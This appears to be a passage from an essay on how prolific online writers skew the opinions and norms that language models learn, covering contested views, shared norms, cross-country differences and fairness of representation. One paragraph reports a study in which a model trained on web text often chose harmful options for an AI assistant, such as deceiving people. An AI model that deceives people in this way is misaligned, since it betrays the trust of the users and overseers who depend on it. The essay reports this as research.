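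Fewer people wrote half of the helpful reviews than wrote half of all reviews, and everyone in the smaller group was also in the larger one. If every review had the same chance of being helpful, the two groups would be about the same size. The difference could mean that the busiest reviewers wrote better reviews. It could also arise if quality varied between reviewers for reasons unrelated to activity, because people who were both prolific and good would then write a larger share of the helpful reviews than of all reviews. A review also needed only one helpful vote to count, and reviews of popular films have more readers who might give one.

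Even well-informed writers can share mistakes. A crowd's average tends to be accurate when its members judge independently, because their errors cancel out. In the 2009 Twitter data, two members of the group that wrote half of the tweets were about 29 times as likely to be linked as two other active users. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper conclude that the members of such a group aren't independent.

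Some people who write a lot online know very little about their subject. The teenager who wrote a third of the Scots Wikipedia's articles didn't speak Scots, and a few thousand active accounts posted most of the links to fake news in 2020. How much someone writes is therefore a poor measure of what they know, unless readers or editors check the work.

The defence also works much better for facts than for values. Someone who has answered 10,000 programming questions probably deserves extra weight on programming, but not on abortion. A doctor may know better than most people what a treatment does, yet have no special authority on whether the public should pay for it.

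### Contested opinions and shared norms

Uneven authorship matters only where writers disagree, because the gap between the average per post and the average per person depends on how much views vary. Suppose again that 10% of users write 80% of the posts:

| | Prolific users who agree | Other users who agree | Share of people | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested opinion | 70% | 50% | 52% | 66% |
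| Shared norm | 90% | 98% | 97% | 92% |

The prolific users differ from the others in both rows, but a model would still learn that nearly everyone accepts the norm. The norm would become a minority view in the text only if fewer than 38% of the prolific users accepted it.

Several findings suggest that much of what models learn is closer to the second row. Liu and colleagues kept only the 200 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans gave different majority answers. If they began with all 1,498 questions in the dataset, the two parties shared a majority answer on most of the rest, so a corpus dominated by either party would often point to the same answer. But the parties can share a majority answer and still differ greatly in how many people chose it, and the questions were about public affairs, not lying or cruelty.

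Political text is also scarce. In the pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined, only about 5% of documents leaned clearly left or right. The other documents also carry values, but a model may learn much the same lessons about helpfulness or honesty from a recipe, a repair manual or a love story, whoever wrote it.

An essay from Cosmos Institute distinguishes "thin" norms, such as the difference between a threat and a request, from "thick" ones, such as a full idea of fairness. Thin norms should survive almost any imbalance among authors, since people who didn't share them could hardly hold a conversation. The essay suggests that thin norms shade into thick ones. Yet two people can agree on what a promise is and still disagree about when to break one, and the choice of authors matters for disagreements of that kind.

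People who agree on a norm may also break it when they write. Most people would probably say that insulting strangers is wrong, but many comments on Naver were uncivil or hateful, especially those from the most active users. A model trained on such comments would learn how people behave there, which differs from what they would endorse in a survey. Prolific posters could therefore change how a model writes even where everyone states the same principles.

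A model also may not apply a shared norm to the character it plays. Tice and colleagues trained a model on ordinary web text, and it often chose the harmful option for an AI assistant, such as deceiving people, which few of the people who wrote that text would defend. The model was fairly small and chose between two options, so some of those choices may have been guesses. But the model trained without text about AI chose the harmful option less often, so text about AI seems to have outweighed some of what the first model had learned about people.

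Countries also differ on which norms are settled. Johnson compared an early Google model, PaLM, with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions. The model's answers about whether people would object to having homosexual neighbours were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. A norm that is nearly universal in one country can be a minority view in another, so which norm a model learns depends on the mix of writers.

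The most direct evidence would come from asking prolific and occasional posters about both politics and moral matters such as honesty, loyalty and cruelty. The surveys of Twitter users covered only parties, presidents and political issues, so they cannot show whether the two groups agree on moral matters, though it seems likely that they do.

### Accuracy and fairness

People in this debate often mix two complaints. One is that a model misrepresents what people think, which is a factual question that surveys can settle. The other is that people who write more have no right to more influence, and that objection remains even if the model represents everyone's views accurately.

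Suppose 30 of 100 people support a policy and each writes four times as many posts as each of the 70 opponents. Supporters then write 63% of the posts. A model that reports 63% support among these people is wrong, and better data or a better prompt could correct the error. But the correct figure doesn't determine what the model should say when asked for its own opinion. It could side with the majority, reflect the 30 to 70 split or decline to answer.

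Accuracy and good conduct can conflict. Cosmos Institute cites a March 2026 study in which base models predicted people's decisions in repeated strategic games better than post-trained models did, by a ratio of nearly ten to one. Post-trained models predicted better in games played only once. Training a model to behave well may therefore make it worse at predicting how people treat one another when cooperation and revenge are possible.

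One argument for giving prolific writers more influence is that anyone could have written more, and a model could not exist without the people who did. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper compare the silent majority online to citizens who choose not to vote. But an election gives each voter one vote, while a corpus may give one person the equivalent of 10,000. Most people who posted on forums ten years ago were also only talking to one another and, unlike voters, didn't know they were taking part in a decision. And some people stayed silent because the discussion was hostile, so their silence was hardly a free choice to leave the matter to others.

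Counting each author once would address the complaint about multiple votes, but lurkers would still have no influence. Liu and colleagues use a different standard, that a model should agree equally often with each of two groups. In the example, that would give supporters of the policy half the influence, although they are 30% of the people. Bender and colleagues would go further and seek out text from communities that the web underrepresents. That could make a corpus fairer but less like an average of the population.
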